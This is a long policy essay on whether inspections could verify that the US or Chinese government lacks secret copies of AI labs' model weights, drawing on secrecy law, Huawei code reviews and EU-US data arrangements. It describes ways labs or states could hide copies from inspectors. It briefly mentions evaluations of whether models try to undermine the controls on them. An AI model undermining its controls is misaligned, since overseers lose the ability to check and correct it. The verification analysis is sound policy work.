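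The British government still refused to confirm that the notice existed. Apple sued in early 2025, and the government asked for even the lawsuit to be kept secret, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal rejected the request in April 2025. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new notice in September, and Privacy International says this one targeted British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's lawsuit because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

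Britain's information regulator decided that freedom-of-information law allowed the Home Office to refuse to confirm or deny whether it held any information about a notice to Apple (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal finally stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal won't consider whether it is lawful until the first half of 2027.

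This is a defeat for official secrecy, but it would be of limited use to a foreign verifier. The judges found that adversaries would learn nothing new if the notice were confirmed, partly because British newspapers had already quoted government officials about it. That reasoning wouldn't apply to an order that had never leaked. Martin adds that the government can withdraw from or settle a case to avoid confirming something.

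The case also suggests that a government can limit what even an ally learns. Apple, an American company, asked the British government for permission to discuss its challenge in more detail with American officials. Britain let it brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff but barred it from going into further detail with Congress, according to a letter from two members of Congress that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal quotes.

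### State secrets in China

An order to a Chinese lab would probably be harder still to discover. China's National Intelligence Law obliges everyone to keep secret any intelligence work they know of. The Law on Guarding State Secrets also covers defence, science and technology, and work to protect national security. Officials can normally keep a matter secret for up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on its classification, and can extend the period. The law's 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", official information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if it got out. An agency's request for model weights would surely fit one of these categories.

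Disclosing a secret access order could lead to a long prison sentence. Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, a person who gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. An American who reveals classified communications intelligence faces up to ten years.

People in China may also be unable to tell in advance what will count as secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a commercial database of Chinese oil wells that he had helped his employer buy. According to his supporters, the authorities classified the database only after the sale. A lab employee would therefore have good reason not to tell a foreign inspector about any contact with officials.

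China has no equivalent of the American reporting bands, and no leading Chinese lab is known to publish a count of its own government's demands. ByteDance's TikTok publishes government requests by country, but the app isn't available in mainland China. A Chinese lab that removed a warrant canary would be taking a serious risk, because officials could treat the removal as a leak.

American secrecy has more gaps than Chinese secrecy. The FBI must inform four congressional committees about its national security letters every six months, and although committee members can't reveal classified details, they can hint at them. In 2011, two years before the phone-records programme leaked, Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government's interpretation of the Patriot Act would shock the public. Chinese officials' instructions sometimes reach the foreign press too. In 2025, it reported that they had advised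 AI researchers not to visit the United States. A request for weights might be less likely to leak than that advice, because it could go to one person rather than many.

### Could a Chinese lab answer an inspector?

A Chinese lab that had received no request might still need permission to prove it. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. A company that does so without approval can be fined up to one million yuan, or five million (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious, and can lose its licence. The maximum fine for refusing to give data to the Chinese police is 500,000 yuan, a tenth of the higher figure.

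Whether Article 36 covers treaty inspectors depends on whom they work for. The law doesn't define a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. An inspector from the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, would probably count. On the ordinary meaning of the words, an inspector from an international organisation probably wouldn't. A lab would still be unwise to act on that reading without asking officials first. The state-secrets rules would apply either way.

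Article 36 also requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in line with treaties China has joined. An agreement could therefore give inspectors standing approval, and China has made a similar concession before. American law requires a US regulator to inspect the auditors of companies whose shares trade in New York, but for more than a decade China blocked inspections on its territory. A Chinese law that took effect in 2020 also barred companies from giving securities documents to foreigners without approval. After Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, the two governments reached an agreement in August 2022. That December the regulator announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

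Beijing can evidently open files to foreign inspectors when it has enough to gain. But the auditors' files were about companies' accounts, while an inspector looking for an access order would be asking Beijing to approve the release of evidence against itself. Washington would face the same conflict of interest. The United States has no general ban like Article 36 on labs sharing their own records, but the government would have to lift a nondisclosure order or declassify a contract before an American lab could show either to a foreigner.

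## Could an on-site inspection show that the government has no access?

Suppose the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their leading AI labs and relax their secrecy rules so that staff may answer questions. An inspector could then find proof that the host government has a copy of a lab's weights. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence that the government has no copy, because a lawful copy leaves few traces at the lab, and everyone who keeps the lab's records has to obey the host government.

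Researchers have mostly designed AI inspections to find things larger than a copy of a model's weights. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, which need so many chips and so much electricity that satellites or customs records may reveal them. Those sources would not reveal a copy of the weights on a drive in a safe. The methods most relevant to weights are visits to data centres and AI developers, where inspectors would read activity logs, check security, audit documents and interview staff. The researchers also list ways to cheat, such as falsifying the logs, concealing code, or moving the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. They warn that inspections may depend on permission from the state under suspicion.

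### Following an inspector through a lab

The inspector might begin with the access logs of the system that stores the weights. A typical entry records the account that opened a file, the time and the machine. If an engineer copied a model for an agency, the logs should contain an entry under the engineer's name or under an automated process the engineer controls.

The lab's own security team could delete that entry. To guard against this, a lab can immediately send each entry to a separate store and include in it a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so that an inspector can detect a deletion. But this protects only what the logging software recorded. For example, a technician could pull a drive from a machine that keeps duplicates and report it as faulty. If the lab encrypts its drives, somebody also has to supply the key. The log of who used the key would be better evidence, though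 the same security team probably runs it.

Network records usually show the destination and size of each transfer, but not its content. A government would struggle to explain a 1.56-terabyte transfer to a ministry, which is enough for all of Kimi K3, but an agency is unlikely to use its own address. It could ask the lab to send the file to a cloud company the lab already uses, and collect it there. The inspector would then also need the cloud company's records, which the host government can order the company to withhold.

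A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. At ten megabytes a second, K3 would take about 43 hours to copy, which gives the security team time to notice a thief. In a lawful transfer, the security team would be helping and could lift the limit. The agency could also avoid the network by having the weights carried by hand, as when OpenAI's representative took o3 to Los Alamos in locked briefcases.

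Interviews look more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, including claims about models and how labs develop them. That seems right for a secret training run, which would need a large team, but copying the weights might take only one or two people. If the lab chooses whom the inspector meets, it can leave them out. Picking names at random from everyone with access to the weights would give the inspector a better chance of meeting someone involved, but the engineer who made the copy is the person most likely to be under government orders to keep quiet. Colleagues who know nothing will honestly deny that a copy was made, and the inspector has no reliable way to tell their answers from a lie.

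If the government obtained a copy of the weights lawfully, the lab's legal department is the most likely place to find clear evidence of it. The files might contain a contract with delivery terms, an invoice, an order, or a lawyer's advice on whether to comply. A contract for delivery of the weights would settle the question. But the American government can classify such a contract, and the lab then has to keep it where foreign inspectors can't go. Lawyers can also refuse to show inspectors the advice they gave the lab. If an officer approached an engineer at a Chinese lab in person, there may be no document at all.

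### When copying is part of the job

Even with complete and accurate logs, an inspector might not recognise a copy made for the government. Security teams usually catch thieves by looking for behaviour that doesn't fit a person's role, such as an accountant opening the model files at night. An administrator authorised to handle those files could copy them without doing anything unusual for the role.

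Labs copy their weights constantly. Each group of chips that serves a model to customers has to load the weights when it starts. Engineers also make backups, send copies to other data centres, convert the weights to smaller formats and load them for tests. If a lab serves a model from 1,000 groups of chips and restarts each group once a week, its storage system will log about 52,000 complete readings of the weights in a year, and an inspector would be looking for a single extra reading made for the government.

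The log entry for that copy might be accurate. Suppose an administrator whose job is to back up models sends one to a storage site during working hours, with her manager's approval, and the log records a backup. If an agency has the keys to the storage site, it can read the weights there, and nothing at the lab will distinguish this backup from the others.

The inspector's best test would be an inventory. The lab would list every copy of the weights it had ever made, and the inspector would check that each one still exists or was destroyed. This could reveal a missing drive, but not a copy that someone made from a drive before putting it back. It would also miss a copy at a defence contractor, unless the lab listed the contractor's machines and the government let the inspector visit them.

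### The argument that nobody can verify it

These difficulties are part of a more general argument that no inspection can establish that a government lacks access. The argument has four premises:

1. Almost all the evidence comes from people whom the host government's law binds, and who may have to hide it.
2. Copying weights removes nothing, so an inspector can't detect a copy by finding a loss.
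3. The government controls the territory. It decides where inspectors may go, and it can keep a drive anywhere else.
4. The government can change its laws after the inspectors leave, or act outside them.

The premises don't all support the same conclusion. One possible conclusion is that nobody *has shown* that a government lacks access, though better evidence might change that, and a much stronger one is that nobody *can* show it.

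Host law binds the witnesses, so their evidence supports only a weaker conclusion than that the government has no access. Two governments could agree to suspend their secrecy rules for inspectors, or to let inspectors install their own logging equipment. Either agreement would be difficult to negotiate, but possible.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so no test of the weights can reveal how many times someone has copied them. If inspectors were present from the first day of a training run and watched every machine that held the weights, they could in principle account for every copy. If the lab had trained the model before they arrived, they would have to rely on the lab's account of that earlier period, even if its records were good.

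Because a government controls its own territory, an on-site inspection can't in practice show that it has no access to the weights. To rule out a copy, inspectors would have to search intelligence agencies, military bases and contractors' offices all at once, since somebody could move a small drive from one to another. No major power would allow that. Such a search is conceivable, so this doesn't prove that verification is logically impossible, but a treaty negotiator can treat it as impossible.

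Even unlimited inspection could not rule out the government using its powers to get the weights later. An inspector who had searched every building in the country would still not know whether the legislature will pass a law next year giving the government access. Inspection can therefore provide evidence about whether a government has a copy of the weights, but very little about whether it could get one.

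An on-site inspection that fell short of certainty would still be worthwhile if it lowered suspicion enough to change what a rival state does. Arms inspections never reach certainty either. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, can't search every building, but states still find its inspections worth having. A secret bomb programme is easier to detect than secret access to model weights, though, since it normally needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it.

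### How much a clean inspection should reassure

A foreign state can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to estimate how much an inspection should change its view. Suppose the state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the host government has a copy of a lab's best model. It sends inspectors, who never raise a false alarm, and they find nothing. How far the state should lower its estimate depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a copy if the government had one.

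If the probability that the government has a copy is 30 percent before an inspection, it has one in 300 out of 1,000 such cases. Inspectors who detect 5 percent of copies would find 15 and miss 285. They would also find nothing in the 700 cases without a copy, so 985 inspections would be clean, and the government would have a copy in 285 of those. A clean inspection would therefore lower the probability from 30 percent to 28.9 percent. If the inspectors detected 90 percent of copies, they would miss 30, and a clean inspection would lower the probability to 30 in 730, or 4.1 percent.

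If *p* is the suspicion before an inspection and *d* is the chance that the inspection would detect a copy if one existed, the suspicion after a clean inspection is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

The percentages are invented, but they show what negotiators would have to argue about. A 5 percent detection rate might be realistic for a visit in which the inspectors read the lab's own logs and talk to people the lab has chosen. To reach 90 percent, they would also need to detect copies at contractors and on classified networks. To bring the foreign state's suspicion below 1 percent, they would have to detect nearly 98 percent of copies. A more distrustful state would remain more suspicious after the same visit. If its suspicion began at 80 percent, a clean inspection with a 90 percent detection rate would lower it to about 29 percent, roughly the same level as the less suspicious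 state's after an inspection with a 5 percent detection rate.

Nobody knows how often inspectors would detect a violation. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to hide a violation and another tries to find it. For example, a lab could secretly copy a model and see whether inspectors notice. Such an exercise would probably overstate the detection rate, because a real government could study how the inspectors work and choose a route they don't check.

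Assuming no false alarms is also generous, given how many ordinary copies a lab makes. If inspectors with a 90 percent detection rate also wrongly flagged one innocent case in five, a clean inspection would still lower the probability that the government has a copy to 5.1 percent. But about a third of their accusations would be false, and a government that did have a copy could cite that error rate whenever inspectors accused it.

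Repeating the inspection helps if each visit has a separate chance of catching what the last one missed. Two independent inspections with 90 percent detection would cut the suspicion from 30 percent to 0.4 percent. But if the 10 percent they miss are the copies at a contractor's site that the inspectors never visit, the second inspection will miss them too, and the suspicion will stay at 4.1 percent however many visits follow. Later visits would then be useful mainly for detecting copies made since the last one. To learn more about the old copies, the inspectors would have to look somewhere else.

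A government that has no access at the time of the inspection could still get it later. Suppose the chance of that is 5 percent each year. The chance that it gets access within five years is then 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. Even after the good inspection, which left a 4.1 percent suspicion that the government already had access, the chance that it has had access by the end of the five years is about 26 percent, mostly because of the risk that it gets access after the inspection.

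### Whistleblowers, courts and leaks

Labs and their staff sometimes disobey the government, though the argument so far assumes they don't. A company might refuse to make a secret copy of the weights, a court might forbid it, an employee might tell the inspectors about the copy, or someone might leak the story.

Wasil and colleagues want governments to encourage whistleblowers with legal protection, anonymous channels and money. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three informants received a total of $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds, a case the company settled for $415 million in 2016. But they warn that a determined state might block employees from contacting the verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy.

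The comparison with finance has a serious flaw here, because the American government pays people to expose banks but would have to protect people who exposed its own secrets to a rival state. American and Chinese law both treat many such disclosures as crimes. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns says that employees may go to government bodies, and lists the Securities and Exchange Commission, two federal labour agencies and California's attorney general. These are sensible places to report fraud or discrimination, but the list doesn't include a foreign inspector, and none of the bodies on it is independent of the American state, broadly understood.

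Employees may also fear for their jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information and said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns. Whoever is right, the dismissals give colleagues a reason to be careful about talking to outsiders, even when no state secret is involved.

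Courts and companies do more to lower the chance of future access than to reveal past access. For example, a public ruling that the Defense Production Act doesn't cover weights would close one legal route until Congress reopened it. If such obstacles cut the yearly chance of new access from 5 percent to 1 percent, the five-year chance would fall from 23 percent to about 5 percent. This gives the United States an advantage as a treaty partner, because Anthropic has fought its government in open court and no Chinese lab is known to have done so. But an outsider who sees no lawsuit can't tell whether a lab agreed to a request or never received one.

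That leaves leaks. The best example is PRISM, the National Security Agency's name for collecting customers' communications from American internet companies, mostly under Section 702. In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published slides about PRISM that Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the agency, had taken from it. The slides listed nine companies and the date collection from each began. Microsoft was first, in September 2007, and Apple was last, in October 2012, so the public learned about Microsoft after almost six years and about Apple after eight months.

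PRISM is good evidence that a large government programme cannot stay secret forever. But disclosure may come too late for a verifier who needs to know now, because a lab may replace its best model in less than eight months.

The leak also left unclear what kind of access the agency had. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies, and reporters first took this to mean that analysts could search those servers themselves. The companies denied it, and several said they had never heard of PRISM. The government's privacy oversight board explained in 2014 that the agency sent the companies identifiers such as email addresses and received the matching communications. So the companies could honestly deny giving direct access while handing over a great deal of data. A leaked slide about a government's "access" to a model could be just as ambiguous.

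Snowden worked on the government's side, so an inspector at Microsoft or Apple would never have met him. Company staff can also expose a programme, as Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, did in 2006. He described a room in the company's San Francisco building where equipment copied internet traffic for the National Security Agency. Klein could see the cables that carried the traffic into the room, and the equipment stayed in place for years. Copying a model wouldn't leave anything as visible at the lab.

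Leaks come out of China as well. In February 2024, someone posted internal files from I-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub, including contracts, price lists and employees' chats. I-Soon was a contractor that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. Snowden's employer was also a contractor, which suggests that a foreign verifier should pay attention to a government's contractors as well as its AI labs.

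A secret copy is more likely to be exposed as more people use it. One drive in an agency's safe might stay secret for decades, but daily use by thousands of analysts would be harder to hide, and a rival state has more to fear from that use. Even so, the absence of a leak is weak evidence that there is no copy. If a secret copy had a 15 percent chance of being exposed each year, a state that saw a 30 percent chance that one existed would lower its estimate only to about 27 percent after a year without a leak.

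### Evaluators who stay

Permanent inspectors could learn much more about a lab than visiting ones could. Outside evaluators have been working inside Anthropic since August 2026, and OpenAI has begun a similar programme.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious people, but outsiders could examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

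METR had by then been at Anthropic for two months, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

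These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't remove anything.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and can ask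 for redactions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would severely limit a foreign verifier, because a rival most wants to know about unreleased models.

Apollo's evaluators may also talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it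 learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

None of these evaluators is looking for government access to weights, so a foreign state can't conclude anything from the fact that they haven't reported it. But their experience gives some idea of what a permanent inspector would gain. Someone who spends months at a lab can learn what its normal backups look like, follow a model from the start of training and notice when a colleague avoids a subject. That should raise the chance of detecting a copy that the lab makes while the inspector is there.

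The gain is limited even with generous access. If three people at a lab of 1,500 know about a copy and an evaluator interviews fifteen employees at random, the chance of meeting any of the three is about 3 percent. Interviewing everyone who can handle the weights would be much more effective, but the three would still have to decide whether to break the law by revealing the copy.

The host country's laws also bind the evaluators. Anyone working in San Francisco has to obey American court orders, and some American laws against disclosing classified information apply even to people without security clearance. It is less clear whether the secrecy order in a national security letter would bind an evaluator who came across the letter by accident, since an evaluator doesn't work for the company and wouldn't be helping it comply. A lab would probably avoid the problem by keeping anything classified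 off the systems that evaluators use. In China, evaluators would face the same laws on espionage and state secrets as the lab's staff.

The labs' evaluators therefore can't announce that the government has ordered a lab to withhold evidence, which an international inspector would need to be free to do. Anthropic agreed in a contract that METR can announce when Anthropic has withheld evidence, but Anthropic couldn't give METR permission to disclose such an order.

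A treaty could protect inspectors from prosecution by the host state for doing their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by giving its inspectors immunities like those of diplomats, and an AI agreement could copy it. The inspectors could then report whatever they found, as well as any room, file or person the government had kept from them. The lab's engineers wouldn't have this immunity, and they would have to go on living under the host government after talking to the inspectors.

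## What happened when states tried to verify foreign governments' access to data and equipment?

No state has publicly tried to verify that a foreign government has no copy of its own labs' model weights. But states have spent years on similar questions about telephone equipment and personal data. Britain studied Huawei's network equipment for a decade before it decided to remove the company from its 5G networks. The European Commission has approved three successive arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies can collect it, and the EU's highest court has struck down two of them. The United States negotiated for years over TikTok's code and data, then passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users.

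### Huawei's code in Banbury

By July 2019 Huawei had an estimated 44 percent of the market in Britain's full-fibre broadband networks and 35 percent in its mobile access networks, according to the UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*. British officials wanted to know whether the equipment contained hidden functions that China could use to spy or to cut off service, or flaws that would let hackers do the same. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ was responsible for checking, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took over in 2016.

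In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, and its staff could read the company's source code. Officials vetted the staff as thoroughly as they vet members of the intelligence services, and approved the list of products to examine. From 2014, an Oversight Board of officials, phone companies and Huawei executives reported on the centre every year. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and found no major problem. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and evaluated 39 products that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*.

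The source code was of limited use on its own because the equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code programmers write. Reading the source code is informative only if the binary in British networks came from it, so the centre tried to rebuild Huawei's binaries from the source code it held and compare them with the ones Huawei had shipped.

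More than eight years after the British centre for inspecting Huawei's code opened, its staff still could not be sure that they were reading the code that ran in British networks. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code. In 2018 the centre had a repeatable build of just one product, and no British phone company could install that version.

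Huawei later improved. For eight builds in 2020, it supplied source code that the centre could link to the deployed product, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). It also promised to do this from December 2020 for every official release of the network products it sold in Britain.

An AI inspector could face the same problem with a lab's logging software. The inspector could read the program that records every copy of the weights, but would also need to confirm that the lab's computers run it.

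### Bad engineering and the Chinese state

In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, the Oversight Board advised that the centre had given assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board lowered this to "only limited assurance" in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*. It repeated that judgment in 2019 and 2020.

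The board's main complaint was about Huawei's engineering. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei required its programmers to use safe functions for handling memory, but in places they had redefined a "safe" function to call the unsafe one, which made the code look compliant without fixing anything. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies.

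These findings are evidence about the quality of Huawei's engineering. The NCSC told the board it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, responded to the 2019 report by saying it confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's technology (Huawei (2019)). That claim goes well beyond what the board found. Analysts who find hundreds of accidental flaws can easily miss a deliberate one, particularly since a competent spy would make it look accidental, and these analysts couldn't match most of the code to the binaries. The report also doesn't show that China was spying through Huawei, although some people cite it as proof.

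The board also didn't examine whether Chinese law could force Huawei to help the intelligence services, as IT World Canada pointed out in its coverage of the 2020 report. The centre had no way to find out, because even with all of Huawei's code, its analysts in Banbury couldn't tell whether an intelligence officer had talked to an engineer in Shenzhen.

### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020 the British government knew about Huawei's bad engineering and China's National Intelligence Law, but it still let the company stay in British phone networks. The NCSC (2020) cited both as reasons to treat Huawei as a high-risk supplier, along with Chinese cyberattacks on Britain and Huawei's market share. It advised phone companies to keep such suppliers out of the core of their networks, which controls everything else, and to limit them to 35 percent of the rest. Officials assumed that somebody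 might one day misuse the equipment, and they intended these restrictions to limit the damage.

In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's use of American technology in making chips. Two months later Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and decided to remove all Huawei equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* gives the American sanctions as the reason. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, or to build new chips with untested tools that the Banbury centre would also have to examine. It thought that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

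Britain and Huawei both wanted the inspections to continue, but the American sanctions nearly ended them too. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the sanctions list, so Huawei might have broken American law by sending its own products and designs to the centre in Banbury. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a new company in November 2020.

Ministers had political reasons as well. In March 2020, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled against their own government over Huawei, and the US government had been pressing Britain to exclude the company. But the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, also puts the sanctions first among the factors behind the reversal.

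The removal became a legal requirement in October 2022. By then the government was giving Chinese law more prominence, and it warned in its notice that the Chinese state could direct Huawei's employees without the company's knowledge. Huawei replied that the government was wrong to think China could compel it to harm Britain, according to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022). The government kept to its assessment. It cited the Oversight Board on engineering quality, but it didn't claim that the centre had ever caught the Chinese state using Huawei's equipment.

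Britain inspected Huawei's products for ten years and learned about them in detail, but it learned almost nothing about the company's relations with the Chinese government. A foreign verifier should expect a similar result from inspecting an AI lab. Britain could at least keep Huawei out of the core of its networks, whereas a foreign state cannot control where a rival government runs a copied model.

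### Europe's test for American law

EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data to countries that protect it poorly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift the restriction for a country by declaring it "adequate", meaning that its data protection is "essentially equivalent" to that under EU law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*). A country can pass even if its intelligence agencies collect Europeans' data, as long as the collection stays within limits and the people affected have some way to challenge it.

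The Commission applies this test by reading the other country's laws, meeting its officials and collecting their written commitments. It doesn't inspect American intelligence agencies' computers and has never had the right to.

The European Commission first approved transfers of personal data to the United States in 2000, under Safe Harbour. After the Snowden leaks of 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data from its European headquarters in Dublin to a country where the government could collect it. The case reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. The judges held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. Europeans also had no legal way to see the data American agencies held on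 them or get it corrected.

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. Its officials reviewed it in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and concluded each time that American protection was adequate. In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield too. The judges found that neither Section 702, which compels companies to help collect foreigners' communications, nor a presidential order on spying abroad limited collection to what was strictly necessary. Complaints went to an ombudsperson in the State Department, who wasn't independent of the government and couldn't give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

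No American official admitted to anything between the Commission's last review and the judgment. The judges and the Commission looked at much the same laws and disagreed about whether those laws were good enough. Legal review has an advantage over inspection because anyone can read a published statute without the host government's permission. Its weakness is that an agency may have a secret interpretation of the statute or may break it.

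### A court that won't say what it found

President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which also restricts the collection of foreign companies' trade secrets. The order requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and lists twelve objectives that can justify it. The president can add objectives, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. A foreign state therefore cannot be sure that the published list covers every purpose for which the agencies may collect data.

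The order also lets Europeans send complaints through their national data protection authorities to a civil liberties officer who works for the Director of National Intelligence, and then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court. The Attorney General appoints the court's judges from outside the government. Three judges hear each case, and they can read classified files and order an agency to delete data. A lawyer with a security clearance argues for the complainant's interests but can't tell the complainant what the files contain.

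The complainant doesn't have to prove that any agency collected their data, which nobody outside the agencies could usually do. The court tells every complainant that it either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, without saying which.

Such a court may well protect people, since it can order data deleted even though the complainant is never told, but it is much less useful for verification. If the United States set up a similar court for model weights, and China complained that an American agency had copied a lab's best model, China would get the same answer whether or not the judges had found a copy.

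### The loss of a watchdog

In July 2023 the Commission approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, relying largely on Biden's order. Commission officials met their American counterparts in Washington a year later, and reported in October 2024 that the United States had set up the safeguards it had promised. The Commission has to repeat the review at least every four years.

The closest thing the EU had to an inspector was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American agency whose members can read classified files and publish their conclusions. The board had written the most detailed public accounts of how Section 702 works, and Biden's order gave it a role in checking the new complaints system every year. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed all three of its Democratic members, which left the board with one member when it needs three to conduct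 official business.

The framework stayed in force. The removals show that relying on a host government's own watchdog is risky, because the government can disable it without breaking any promise to foreigners. A treaty on weights that depended on an American or Chinese oversight body would have the same weakness unless it specified what would happen if that body stopped working.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He sits on the board of the French data protection authority but brought the case in his own name (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the new American court isn't independent, and that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. On 3 September 2025 the General Court rejected his case. It found that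 the American judges had enough protection from dismissal, and that they could review bulk collection afterwards.

The General Court judged the framework by the facts of July 2023, when the Commission had approved it, so the 2025 removals didn't count. The court left later events to the Commission, which can keep checking the framework as American law changes, according to BCLP's *The EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge*. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework vulnerable to political shifts in Washington.

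Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025)). According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, he wants the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision or, failing that, to send the case back. The Court had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

### The framework in late 2026

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that American companies make under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In July the EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the framework.

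EU and US officials played down the ruling at a conference in November (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the Data Privacy Framework, not government access. More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the framework, so the Commission has a strong reason to avoid finding a fatal flaw in it.

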